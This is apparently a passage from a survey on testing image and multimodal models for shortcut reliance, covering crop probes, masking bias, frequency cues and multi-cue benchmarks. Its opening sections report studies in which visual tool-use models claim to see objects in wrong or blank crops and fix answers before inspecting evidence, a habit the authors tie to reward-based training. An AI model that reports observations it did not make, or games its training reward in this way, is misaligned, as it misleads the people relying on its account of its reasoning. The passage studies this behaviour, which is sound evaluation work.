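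Zhao and colleagues did so with V\*, a benchmark that includes questions about small details in large pictures. They stopped each model at its first request and returned one of four images: a crop centred on the object in question, a random crop without the object, a plain grey image or a plain black one. A language model then judged whether the next passage of the reply claimed the object was visible. The table gives the share of replies that made this claim.

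| Model | Correct crop | Random crop | Grey image | Black image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 98.4% | 98.8% | 97.6% | 98.0% |
| PixelReasoner | 97.7% | 56.9% | 95.3% | 95.1% |
| CodeV | 12.1% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| FaithTwI | 91.3% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 0.0% |

DeepEyes answered that the object was present whatever input it received, while CodeV usually answered that it was absent, even when the crop showed it. CodeV would therefore have ranked first of the four models on a test with only wrong crops, and DeepEyes would have ranked first on a test with only correct ones. Both kinds of crop are necessary because a model that always gives the same answer can score well on one kind alone, which is also why a classifier's accuracy has to be compared with that of a constant answer.

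The results also depend on which wrong crop the test uses. PixelReasoner made many more false claims about blank images than about random crops. If the test had used only blank images, PixelReasoner would have looked almost as bad as DeepEyes.

To check the automatic judge, four people labelled 672 of the replies. On the replaced images, the judge's labels matched theirs 95.6% of the time. The judge was less reliable at deciding whether the models' own, unreplaced crops showed the object, so the team based its main comparison on replaced crops.

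#### Answers written before the crop arrives

DeepEyes often chose an answer before it received any crop. Asked about the colour of a cart, for example, it wrote that the cart was green, chose the matching option and only then requested a crop. Zhao and colleagues found that it stated or clearly implied an answer before the first crop for 88.0% of the questions, and that 95.2% of these early answers matched its final one. PixelReasoner gave early answers for 21.8% of the questions and CodeV for 8.2%, so early answers cannot explain most of these two models' errors.

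The team suspects the habit comes from training. These models learn by trying many questions and receiving a reward when the final answer is right. If the full picture is enough to answer a question, a model can ignore the crop and still receive the reward. When the team repeated DeepEyes' training, the model's accuracy on V\* without crops rose from 71.9% to 83.3%. Over the same period, the share of random crops in which it reported seeing the object rose from 51.7% to 100%.

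The fourth model in the table, FaithTwI, is the team's attempt to prevent this. Its training used mainly questions that satisfy

accuracy with the correct crop − accuracy with the full picture alone ≥ δ

where δ is a minimum improvement. The team recalculated both accuracies throughout the training, because a question that needs a crop at first may become answerable without one.

Most of FaithTwI's improvement on the replaced-crop test came from worked examples rather than from this selection. Training began with 1,000 such examples, and some closely resembled the test, showing a first crop that missed the object and then a reply that recognised the miss and tried elsewhere. Without these examples, the model reported seeing the object in 96.3% of random crops. With the examples but without the selection and a related reward, the rate was 7.4%, compared with 2.2% for the full method. The selection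 may have mattered more for accuracy on HR-Bench 8K, a benchmark of very large pictures, where the full method scored 77.3% and the version without the selection and reward scored 71.9%.

### Whether a replaced crop changes the answer

A false statement about a crop does not show that the crop affected the final answer. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, measured that effect for six open models. They replaced every crop that a model requested with one of the same shape from a random place in the same picture. They also ran each model without the ability to request crops. These are the results on V\*:

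| Model | No crops | Real crops | Random crops | Reached the request limit with random crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% | 0% |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% | 0% |
| PixelReasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0% | 86.4% | 38.2% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% | 59.2% |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% | 84.8% |

DeepEyes and Thyme scored almost as high with random crops as with real ones on all five benchmarks, so their accuracy on these questions hardly depends on what the crops show.

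The large drops in the lower half of the table show that the models react to the content of their crops, but they are a poor measure of how much real crops help. Mini-o3 lost 64 points with random crops, although real crops had improved its accuracy by only 5.5 points over using none. It had the full picture throughout and could answer 82.3% of the questions from that alone. But when given random crops, it often wrote that the crop did not match its request, requested another, and continued until it reached the limit. When Wang and colleagues forced the models to answer at the limit, accuracy recovered somewhat but remained well below the score with real crops.

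#### The effect of a single crop

To isolate one crop, the team kept everything the model had written up to and including the request, and changed only the image that came back. They then read off the probabilities of the answer options and computed

gap = p(right option) − p(most likely wrong option)

The value of the crop is the gap after the real crop minus the gap after a random crop. The text of the request is the same in both cases, so the subtraction removes any effect of writing it.

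For DeepEyes, the gap rose by an average of 0.412 after a real crop and 0.359 after a random one, so the rise was 87% as large even when the crop showed the wrong place. This fits the finding that DeepEyes usually writes its answer before the crop arrives. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the gap rose by 0.200 after a real crop and only 0.001 after a random one.

A model's request for a crop may be reasonable even if the crop has no measurable value. In 64% of Qwen3-VL-8B's requests, the gap was already above 0.95, so a crop could add almost nothing. In the other 36%, a real crop was worth 0.55 more than a random one. Averaging over all requests, or using easy questions, will therefore underestimate how much this model relies on its crops when it is unsure.

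#### Questions that require a crop

*VisualNeedle* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents 300 questions that models should be unable to answer from the question alone or from a single look at the full picture. The pictures show crowded streets, shelves, maps and dense documents. In 99% of the questions, the detail that decides the answer takes up at most 1% of the picture.

All nine models scored below 10% when given only the text. With the full picture but no crops, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 16.3% and GPT-5.4 scored 14.3%. When the models could request crops, these scores rose to 56.0% and 31.2%. GPT-5.4 improved less even though it requested three times as many crops per question (11.1 against 3.7), so the number of requests is a poor measure of how useful the crops are. The majority answer of three people was right 63% of the time.

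The higher scores could come partly from the extra reasoning steps rather than from the crops. To test this, the team replaced the crops with black images of the same size, and reports that success on these questions depends on the real crops. The results for Mini-o3 suggest some caution with this kind of test, because a model may also do badly if it uses up its requests trying to replace the black images.

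Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 are the newest closed models in these crop experiments. We found no crop or object-removal tests of the strongest models of late 2026, so it is unclear how much those models depend on the crops they request.

### Crops that make a right answer wrong

A well-placed crop can also mislead a model. *LookWise* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a street picture with the question "What is prohibited when driving on the street?" The model correctly answered "speeding" from the full picture. When the team added a crop of a road sign with the words "20 ZONE" and "SLOW DOWN", the model answered with the sign's instruction, "slow down".

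The sign was relevant and the model still had the full picture, so it had lost no information. The crop apparently led the model to give the words on the sign too much weight. In a crop test, the same error could look like evidence that the model needs the street background.

Shen and colleagues also compared models' confidence before and after adding a crop, measuring it as the average probability of the words in the answer. Confidence rose for some questions but stayed the same or fell for others, which tended to be those the model had been confident about from the start. Their method therefore adds a crop only when the model's confidence in its first answer is low.

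Cropping a picture can remove evidence needed to answer the question. A crop of a bicycle is enough to answer "What colour is the bicycle?" but not "Is the bicycle to the left or right of the motorcycle?" The evidence needed depends on the question, so a tester has to check each crop together with its question. If a person can't answer the question from the crop, a wrong answer from the model isn't evidence that the model relies on a shortcut.

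## When crop results raise false alarms or miss a shortcut

A model can fail on a crop that a person could classify, because the crop looks unlike the model's training pictures. A tester who blames the missing background in that case raises a false alarm. The crop test can also miss a shortcut, showing nothing unusual even though the model relies on one.

### Enlarged crops

Enlarging a crop makes everything in it look bigger, and a convolutional network has no built-in way of recognising an object at a new size. It has to learn each size from its training pictures. Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019), in *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*, worked out which sizes standard training provides. During training, the program enlarges random crops, while at test time it uses the central square of the picture. For the same object in the same square picture, the two sizes are related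 by

size at test / size in training = σ × (L/K)

Here σ is the side length of the training crop as a fraction of the image's side length, K is the input size, and L is the length of the image's shorter side after it is shrunk for testing. L/K is usually about 1.15, and σ ranges from 0.28 to 1. An object can therefore look only a third as large at test time as in training, and on average it looks about 0.8 times as large.

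Small patches lie far outside this range. In a picture of 256 by 256 pixels, the smallest training rectangle is about 72 pixels wide, and the program magnifies it 3.1 times to fill a 224-pixel input. A 20-pixel patch from the background tests must be magnified 11.2 times to fill the same input. A blade of grass in such a patch looks 3.6 times as wide as it ever did in training, and is also blurred.

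Many convolutional networks also accept smaller inputs, so a tester could leave the crop at its own size, but this changes the values that reach the final classifier. A ResNet-50 averages over a final grid of 7 by 7 positions for a 224-pixel input, but only 2 by 2 for a 64-pixel input. With so few positions to average, the share of averages that were exactly zero rose from 0.5% to 29.8%, and the share above 2 rose from 1.2% to 11.9%. The classifier had not learned to handle such values.

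Touvron's team measured the effect on accuracy by giving a ResNet-50, trained at 224 pixels, the same ImageNet pictures at several sizes:

| Input size in pixels | 64 | 128 | 224 | 288 | 448 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 29.4% | 65.4% | 77.0% | 78.4% | 76.6% |

At 64 pixels the network lost almost 48 points, even though each input showed the same part of the picture, including the object and its surroundings. Part of the loss comes from missing detail, which would also make the task harder for people. A tester who saw a similar loss on 64-pixel crops could easily attribute it to the missing background. Doubling the input size caused almost no loss, so moderate magnification seems harmless for this network. The experiment did not cover elevenfold magnification or the resulting blur.

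A tester can check for lost detail by shrinking the whole picture until the object has as few pixels as in the crop, then enlarging it again. If accuracy falls as much as it does on the crops, lost detail is enough to explain the fall. Touvron and colleagues' remedy was to train the last layers a little further at the new size, which brought a ResNet-50 trained at 224 pixels to 79.8% accuracy at 320 pixels. In a crop test, however, further training on crops could teach the network to use a cue it had previously ignored.

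Enlarging crops can also create a cue. Suppose the cow pictures are 4,000 pixels wide and the camel pictures 400, and the tester cuts crops a twentieth as wide as each picture. When enlarged, the 200-pixel cow crops stay sharp, while the 20-pixel camel crops become blurred. A new model trained on these crops could tell the classes apart by blur, even if the full pictures look equally sharp when reduced to 224 pixels. Reducing all pictures to the same size before cropping prevents this.

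### Blank areas

Covering part of a picture leaves the rest at its usual size, but the cover itself can affect the answer. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blackened squares of 16 by 16 pixels in ImageNet pictures and recorded a ResNet-50's answers. As the black area grew, the answers shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Once a quarter of the picture was black, the network's new answers were mostly unrelated to its original ones. In one example, it called a flatworm a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which squares were black. Scattered black squares look a little like a crossword, so the network was probably responding to the squares themselves.

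The team calls this missingness bias. It can easily cause a false alarm in a test of background reliance, because the model's answer may change as soon as the tester blackens some of the background. In the experiment, the ResNet-50's answers changed quickly even when the team blackened the least relevant squares first.

In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) describe a vision transformer that correctly detected a tumour in a brain scan. When they blackened irrelevant parts of the scan, the model classified it as "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. Over many scans, blackening patches shifted the predictions towards "healthy", even when the researchers spared the central patches, where a tumour was most likely to be.

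The bias can be measured by comparing how often the model gives each answer before and after masking:

bias = Σ qₖ log(qₖ/pₖ)

Here pₖ is the share of original pictures that the model assigns to class k, and qₖ is the share of masked pictures that it assigns to that class. If a model calls 50% of the scans healthy before masking and 90% afterwards, the bias is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. The bias is zero when the shares stay the same, even if many answers change. For instance, ten scans might switch from "tumour" to "healthy" while ten others switch the other way. A tester should therefore also count the changed answers.

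#### Ways to reduce the bias

A vision transformer works on a list of patches, so a tester can delete patches from the list instead of painting them black. When Jain and colleagues did this, the transformer usually kept its original answer, even with large parts of the picture missing. When the answer did change, it was usually to something related, such as "sea slug" for the flatworm. The tester has to delete the patches before they exchange information, or traces of the deleted region may survive in neighbouring patches, as in the token experiments by Lan and colleagues. The brain-scan model was also a transformer, so using a transformer doesn't help if the tester paints the patches black.

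A convolutional network cannot skip patches in this way. Jain and colleagues trained a new ResNet-50 on pictures with half the squares blacked out at random, and its answers were much more stable. But the new network may use the background differently from the one being tested.

Sridhar and colleagues leave the model unchanged and correct its class scores:

z′ = Wz + b

Here z is the list of scores for a masked picture, and W and b together contain only six numbers when there are two classes. A program fits these numbers to examples so that the corrected answer on a masked picture matches the model's answer on the whole picture. The team reports that this often works as well as remedies that take more computation.

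In a crop test, however, this goal could hide a real shortcut. If a model answers "cow" because of the grass, and blackening the grass changes its answer, the program tries to restore "cow". It can't repair each answer separately because it applies the same correction to every picture, but it could still make a class that depends on its background look more stable than it is. It is safer to leave nothing blank and compare results when objects are placed on backgrounds from the same class and on random ones, as Xiao and colleagues did in ImageNet-9.

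### Models that could use the context but don't

High accuracy on context-only crops is a false alarm if the model bases its decision on the object whenever one is visible. The clearest test of this comes from language models. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) studied a task in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true, makes it false, or does neither.

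In SNLI, a large collection of such pairs, the wording of the hypothesis often reveals the answer. A model trained on the hypotheses alone was right 70% of the time, and one trained on both sentences was right 91% of the time. The hypothesis-only model corresponds to an image model trained on context-only crops. Its success might suggest that the model trained on both sentences also relies mostly on the hypothesis.

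To find out, Srikanth and Rudinger selected pairs that simple models could solve from such cues, and rewrote the premise to change the right answer. For example, one hypothesis was that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise, that she was walking an ox in a green field, made this false. They changed the premise to an ox carrying her through the Sahara, which made it true. The rewritten pairs are the text equivalent of conflict images, because the cues in the hypothesis still suggest the old answer.

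The model given both sentences was right on about 73% of the 300 rewritten SNLI pairs, so it was not simply following the hypothesis. A model that only counts words and short phrases, and so captures little of how the sentences relate, was right on 16%. But 73% is well below the first model's usual 91%, and on pairs whose right answer changed from "neither" to "true", it was right on only 42%. The "they don't" in the paper's title is therefore too strong, and the paper also reports that the models overcome these cues in many cases but not all.

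### Context as legitimate evidence

Even when a model clearly relies on context, people can disagree about whether that is a shortcut. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, define shortcuts as unintended decision rules that fail to generalise, and they include reliance on the background. On this view, someone who asks for a cow detector does not want one that relies on grass. The link between cows and grass comes partly from how people collected the photographs. A model that uses this link will make its errors on unusual pictures, such as a cow on a motorway, where a correct answer may matter most.

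One counterargument is that some links between objects and their surroundings are real and stable. A weed may prefer a certain soil, and the skin around a lesion may show signs of disease. People also use surroundings to recognize things.

The cow-and-camel example shows what a sensible use of context would look like. On grass there were 950 cows and 50 camels, so before anyone looks at the animal, the odds are 19 to 1 in favour of a cow. If the ground and the animal's appearance are otherwise unrelated, the appearance multiplies these odds:

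odds of a cow = odds from the ground × odds from the appearance

Suppose the grass favours "cow" by 19 to 1, but a clear photograph shows an animal whose appearance favours "camel" by 100 to 1. The combined odds are 100 to 19 for a camel, or about 5 to 1, so "camel" is the right answer despite the grass. If the animal is a distant blur that favours "camel" by only 2 to 1, the combined odds are 19 to 2 for a cow. "Cow" is then the best guess, and a model that ignored the grass would be wrong more often on such pictures.

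Where camels on grass are as common as cows on grass, the odds from the ground are 1 to 1, so the same blur is more likely to be a camel. A model that still multiplies by 19 will get it wrong. Whether its use of the ground is a shortcut therefore depends on whether the link between ground and animal holds where people will use the model. But a model that fails on a clear picture of a camel on grass gives the ground too much weight even for the original collection.

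A context-only crop cannot show whether a model relies on a shortcut, because a model that weighs cues sensibly would also predict "cow" when shown only the grass. The tester has to decide before the test which regions count as evidence and where people will use the model. It is easy to rule out the ink marks on skin photographs, since new patients won't have them. Deciding whether the skin around the lesion counts as evidence takes medical knowledge.

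### Cues that stop working in the crop

A frozen model may stop responding to a cue if cropping makes the cue look unfamiliar, so a low score on context-only crops, such as EfficientNet-b0's on ImageNet-9, does not rule out a shortcut. The low score is stronger evidence that the model ignores the context if the tester trains another network to use the cue and that network scores high on the same crops.

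### Cues that work only together with the object

Some cues predict nothing by themselves, so even a new model trained on context-only crops cannot find them. Suppose a botanist photographs healthy and diseased leaves on grey and black surfaces. Because of how the assistants laid out the leaves, the surface and the direction of the stalk together give away the label:

| Surface | Stalk points | Label | Share of pictures |
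|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | Left | Healthy | 25% |
| Grey | Right | Diseased | 25% |
| Black | Left | Diseased | 25% |
| Black | Right | Healthy | 25% |

Each column holds one bit of information, a choice between two values. Half of the leaves on grey are healthy, and so are half of those on black, so the surface alone predicts health no better than chance. The same is true of the stalk's direction. A model that combines the two classifies every leaf correctly without using any signs of disease.

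This model scores 50% on crops that show only the surface, so a tester might conclude that it doesn't use the background. It also scores about 50% when the leaf is cut out and shown alone, but the tester might blame that on the unfamiliar blank surroundings. Moving each leaf to the other surface shows that the model does use the background, because every answer changes and accuracy falls to 0%. A test for this kind of cue has to change the background while keeping the object in view.

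Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built a similar example for premises and hypotheses. They added one code word to each sentence, and the pair of code words gave the label. A in the premise meant "true" if the hypothesis contained B, "false" if it contained F, and "neither" if it contained D. Every code word appeared equally often with each of the three labels, so a model can use the code to label every pair correctly, but only if it reads both sentences.

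They also found a weaker cue of this kind in the real SNLI data. A hypothesis-only model was right on 70.1% of the pairs. Adding the last noun of the premise raised accuracy to 74.6%, which eliminated 15% of the first model's errors. The noun should reveal little about the label by itself, since annotators wrote one hypothesis for each label from the same premise.

In one pair, the added noun was "camera" and the hypothesis was that a young boy is crying. The model correctly answered that the hypothesis was false. In similar training pairs, a child smiles at a camera in the premise and cries in the hypothesis. The two words together therefore predict the label in this collection, even though "camera" doesn't contradict "crying". Some of the other gains may be more legitimate, because a noun such as "train" can be relevant to a boy playing with toys.

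Photographs could contain similar cues. For example, the contrast between an object and its surroundings depends on the brightness of both, so a crop of only one does not show it.

### Cues without a location

A cue can also be spread over the whole picture. Any picture can be described as a sum of regular stripe patterns, from a few broad stripes to very fine ones. The number of stripes that fit across the picture is the pattern's frequency. Each pattern covers the entire picture, so a tester can't cut out a cue that consists of certain frequencies.

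In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues looked for such cues in networks trained on ten ImageNet classes. For each class, they removed one frequency at a time and recorded how much the network's loss rose. They then tested the network on images containing only the 5% of frequencies whose removal had raised the loss most. A ResNet-18 still recognised 80% of the zebras, 80% of the Siamese cats and 54% of the container ships, but none of the wagons.

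The filtering can also bias the network's answers, much as black squares do. When the team applied the container-ship filter to pictures of the other nine classes, the network called 19% of them container ships. With the Siamese-cat filter, a network trained on pictures with artistic textures still recognized 98% of the Siamese cats, but it also called 55% of the other pictures Siamese cats. High accuracy on filtered pictures of one class is therefore hard to interpret without the error rate on the others.

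Removing one frequency at a time can miss frequencies that work only in combination, as with the surface and the stalk. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, therefore tested groups of frequencies. Their program tries many random groups, keeps those on which the network does best for a class, and searches within them for smaller ones. Each of six rounds keeps 60% of the remaining area, which leaves 0.6⁶, or about 5%, of all frequencies. On the ten-class task, the new search raised accuracy on filtered airliners from 8% to 88%, and on filtered oxen from 2% to 90%. They chose the groups using training pictures and measured accuracy on test pictures, so trying many groups does not by itself explain the high accuracy.

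The new method was also fast enough to run on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. It took about 220 hours, and the team estimates that the old one would have needed 8,500. The team tested two ResNets and two transformers, and each could often recognise some classes from a small share of the frequencies. In the most extreme case, a ResNet-18 recognised 66% of the ordinary pictures of window screens and 94% of the filtered ones, so the frequencies that the filter removed had been lowering its accuracy.

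#### Frequency cues in new test sets

The team then divided the classes into those with and without such a shortcut, and compared them on other test sets:

| Test set | Pictures | Classes with a frequency shortcut, compared with the others |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-v2 | New photographs, collected in the same way as ImageNet | Better |
| ImageNet-C | Photographs with added noise, blur or weather effects | Better |
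| ImageNet-Sketch | Drawings | About the same |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions | Worse |

New photographs and moderately damaged ones mostly keep the textures that these frequencies represent, so the shortcut still works there. Good results on ImageNet-v2 or ImageNet-C may therefore be weak evidence of what a model has learned beyond texture. Drawings and toys have different textures, so the shortcut no longer helps.

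The comparison is between different classes, so other causes may explain part of the difference. Classes with a distinctive texture could be easier to recognise in photographs. Texture can also be part of the object, as with a zebra's stripes. Strong reliance on these frequencies also did not always go with poor results. Of the four networks, the transformer CCT had the most shortcut classes. It was about as accurate as a ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet pictures (80.6% against 80.1%) but more accurate on ImageNet-C (57.7% against 48.9%). The team attributes this to other features that CCT had also learned.

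The earlier frequency study included a test set of artworks, toys and sculptures from related classes, and its results are less clear. A ResNet-18 scored 43% on fishing vessels, which share textures with the container ships in the training set, compared with 37% on the average class. Tabby cats were expected to benefit from resembling Siamese cats, but the network scored only 27% on them. It scored 3% on horses, which it had to label as zebras to be correct, although "ox", another of the ten classes, is hardly a worse answer.

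Cropping disturbs frequency cues instead of isolating them. If a pattern repeats every 4 pixels, enlarging a 20-pixel patch to 224 pixels makes it repeat about every 45 pixels, and the network may no longer recognise it. A tester who suspects such a cue has to filter whole images.

### More than one shortcut

A network can also pass a test for one cue while relying on another. Li and colleagues found an example in ImageNet, where many training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the centre, giving the name of a factory or a contact person. None of the validation pictures of cartons has this watermark, so no crop of them could have revealed that a network relied on it. A ResNet-50 was right on only 48% of these pictures, compared with 76% over all classes.

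The team therefore built ImageNet-W by adding a translucent Chinese watermark to the centre of every validation picture. The ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, but its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points, which is strong evidence that the network treats the watermark as a sign of a carton. Across a wide range of models, overall accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points. Larger models and those trained on more data often lost less, but all were affected. Even versions of CLIP, which learn from captioned web pictures, became 12 to 16 points more accurate on cartons, a gain of six to eight of the 50 carton pictures in the validation set.

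The carton shortcut probably does not explain the ResNet-50's whole loss of 26.7 points. The model's average probability for "carton" across all pictures rose by only 7.6 points. If the model assigned "carton" a probability of 50% whenever it predicted that label, it would have predicted it for about 15% of the pictures. The characters may have caused the remaining errors by covering part of the object or making the picture look unfamiliar.

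#### Two cues at once

Li and colleagues made the UrbanCars dataset to study shortcuts in combination. Each picture is a composite of a car in the centre, a background, and a second object on the right, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The network must classify the car as an urban type, such as a hatchback, or a country type, such as a truck. In training, the background matches the type of car 95% of the time, and so does the second object. The two cues vary independently, so neither matches the car in only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the pictures.

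A ResNet-50 scored 97.6% on pictures with this mix. Its accuracy was 15.3 points lower when only the background was unusual and 11.2 points lower when only the second object was. When both were unusual, accuracy fell by 69.2 points to about 28%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The two separate drops add up to only 26.5 points.

A simple score shows why separate tests can miss so much. Suppose the car contributes 1.5 points to the right answer, and each cue adds 1 point when it agrees with the car and subtracts 1 when it doesn't:

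- Both cues agree: 1.5 + 1 + 1 = 3.5
- One cue disagrees: 1.5 + 1 − 1 = 1.5
- Both cues disagree: 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5

The answer is right as long as the total is positive. Changing either cue alone leaves it right, so the tester has to change both to make it wrong. A held-out test doesn't help either, since only two or three pictures in 1,000 would have both cues wrong.

#### Repairs that strengthen another shortcut

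Li and colleagues also tried to remove the shortcuts. One method was the worst-group training from the Waterbirds experiments, which needs labels for the cue. They ran it with labels for the background, the second object, or both. The table shows how many points each network lost on unusual pictures.

| Training | Accuracy, usual mix | Loss, unusual background | Loss, unusual object | Loss, both unusual |
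|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Worst-group, background labelled | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Worst-group, second object labelled | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Worst-group, both labelled | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

Labelling only the background made the network much less sensitive to it, but more than doubled the loss from an unusual second object. Labelling only the second object had the opposite effect. A team that reduced its model's reliance on the background and then repeated only the background test would report success, even though the model now relied more on the objects beside the car.

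On ImageNet, the evidence for such trade-offs is weaker, because the measured increases in shortcut reliance are so small that they could be due to chance. The team retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 on pictures with random watermarks, which cut its accuracy loss on ImageNet-W from 25.4 to 5.8 points. Its background gap on ImageNet-9 rose from 5.19 to 5.34 points, a difference of about six pictures. Training on altered textures raised the gain on watermarked cartons from 30 to 36 points, a difference of three pictures out of 50.

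The last row of the UrbanCars table shows results for the team's own method. It trains a separate final layer for each kind of altered picture, such as one with a swapped background, and uses another classifier to weight the layers. The method reduced reliance on both shortcuts with little loss of ordinary accuracy. It does not need labels for individual pictures, but someone has to know which kinds of cue to alter, and the carton watermark had been in ImageNet for about ten years before Li and colleagues reported it.

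## What a crop probe must contain

A tester who suspects a particular cue can avoid many false alarms and misses by preparing several versions of each picture and deciding in advance how to read the results. A usable test has six steps:

1. Name the suspected cue and where it appears. "The background" is too vague, because it could mean the grass, the sky or the traces of a camera.
2. Write down the accuracy to expect on each version of the pictures if the model uses the cue, and if it uses the object.
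3. Make paired versions of the same pictures: the full picture, a context-only crop, an object-keeping crop without the cue, and a conflict version.
4. Have people check what each crop shows.
5. Fix the rule for choosing crops before running the model on them.
6. Report the results for every version, including those where nothing happened.

### Making and checking the versions

If the suspected cue is the ground in photographs of cows and camels, the context-only crop is a square of ground. The object-keeping crop takes more care, because a rectangle around a standing cow also includes the grass between its legs. The tester can crop to the head and back against the sky, or cut the animal out with a mask. For the conflict version, the tester pastes the cow onto sand, and also onto a different patch of grass to measure the effect of pasting, as Xiao and colleagues did in ImageNet-9.

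*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes paired versions of small pictures of clothing. One version keeps the garment and replaces everything else with the dataset's average colour. The other keeps only the planted cue, such as a coloured patch or a background photograph. When the cue is a background photograph, the average colour also fills the garment's area to hide its shape. The outline may still be visible if the filled area follows it, so filling a box is safer. For networks trained without a planted cue, the cue-only picture is a uniform colour. It is a useful check on the test because no network can do better than guess on it.

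The people who check the crops should not see the full pictures first. The tester can ask them to name the animal in an object-keeping crop. For a context-only crop, it is better to ask whether any part of an animal is visible, because a person might also guess "cow" from a meadow.

A crop probe also needs a check that the cue has changed. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) used one program to edit suspected cues in pictures and a second to reject bad edits. The accepted edits rarely damaged the object, but only 14% to 43% changed the type of background. A model that kept its answer on the remaining pictures might still have been using the background.

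With a few hundred crops, people can check them all. With many more, they can check a random sample, but a clean sample leaves some doubt. If they find no mistakes in 50 crops, the share of bad crops could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/50) = 5.8%

at 95% confidence.

The crop rule should be specific enough for another tester to produce the same crops, such as "a square one quarter as wide as the picture, in the lower corner farther from the animal". The same rule must apply to both classes, or the choice of crop could reveal the label.

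Reporting results for every version matters most when pictures contain several cues, because a single score can hide a loss. Alavi trained networks on bird pictures with two misleading cues, the background and a watermark. Each cue can agree or disagree with the bird, which gives four groups of pictures. Training on pictures with swapped backgrounds raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. But accuracy fell from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was misleading, a loss that the worst-group score alone would not show.

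### Reading the pattern

In the cow-and-camel example (r = 0.95), the cue-based model and the object-based model both score 95% on full pictures. On crops of the ground alone, the cue-based model still scores 95%, while the object-based model scores 50%, which is chance level. On crops of the animal without the ground, the scores reverse.

The table also includes a model that scores 95% on full pictures but only 50% on every type of crop, which is chance with two equally common classes, perhaps because enlarged crops differ from its training pictures. Two more models use both the animal and the ground. One uses the ground only when the animal is unclear, as it is in 10% of the pictures, and the other uses the animal only when no ground is visible.

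| Model | Full picture | Ground only | Animal only | Crop with both | Conflict picture | Pattern suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object-based | 95% | 50% | 95% | 95% | 95% | Object use |
| Cue-based | 95% | 95% | 50% | 95% | 0% | Cue use |
| Animal first, ground if unclear | 99.5% | 95% | 95% | 99.5% | 90% | Mixed use, mostly the object |
| Ground first, animal if no ground | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0% | Mixed use, mostly the cue |
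| Fails on every crop | 95% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% to 95% | General fragility |

Results from any one type of crop can mislead. On the ground-only crops, the fragile model looks like the object-based one, and on the animal-only crops it looks like the cue-based one. The crop with both reveals the problem, because the model fails even though the crop contains everything it needs. In that case the crops can't show which rule the model follows on full pictures, so the tester has to use uncropped conflict pictures instead.

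The two mixed models score the same on the ground alone and on the animal alone, although one mostly uses the animal and the other ignores it whenever the ground is visible. Only the conflict pictures separate them clearly. A test without conflict pictures can show that a model is able to use both cues, but not which one it follows when they disagree.

These values are idealised. A real object-based model might score 80% on the animal alone because the crop is blurred, and 55% on the ground crops because a few of them include a hoof. The tester should look at the differences between columns and the uncertainty in those differences, rather than expect the scores to match one row exactly.

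Recording the class scores as well as the answers helps when several cues point to the same class. In one of Alavi's experiments, networks learned from pictures with eight planted cues. Randomising one cue rarely changed an answer, because the other seven still supported it. Counting changed answers revealed no cues in three of five training runs, while measuring changes in the class scores revealed all eight.

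### What to compare the scores with

Uniform chance is the right baseline only when the classes are equally common. Otherwise the tester also needs the majority baseline.

But comparing accuracy only with the majority baseline can hide a real signal, as it would have for OpenSprayer, so the tester should also report a class-balanced score such as macro recall. Macro recall uses all the crops, whereas a balanced subset discards many of them, and the result could depend on which crops are kept. A tester who prefers a subset should draw many random subsets and report the spread of the scores.

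#### Control crops

A control crop has the same size and resolution as the crop under test but comes from elsewhere in the picture. If a model scores 95% on squares of ground and 50% on equal squares of sky, the information is probably in the ground. If it scores 95% on both, the cue may be the light or a camera trace that covers the whole picture. The control for an object-keeping crop is an equally large crop that keeps both the animal and the ground, as in the table.

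A crop probe needs a control that uses the same operation as the real edit without changing the cue. One such placebo edit is replacing a land background with another land background. Alavi first tested possible cues by editing them and comparing the shift in class scores with the shift from harmless pixel changes. This test wrongly confirmed 10 of 30 placebo edits. The number fell to zero when placebo edits served as the control. Alavi introduced this control after seeing the problem, so the comparison somewhat favours it, but it still shows that a large edit can move the scores for reasons unrelated to the cue.

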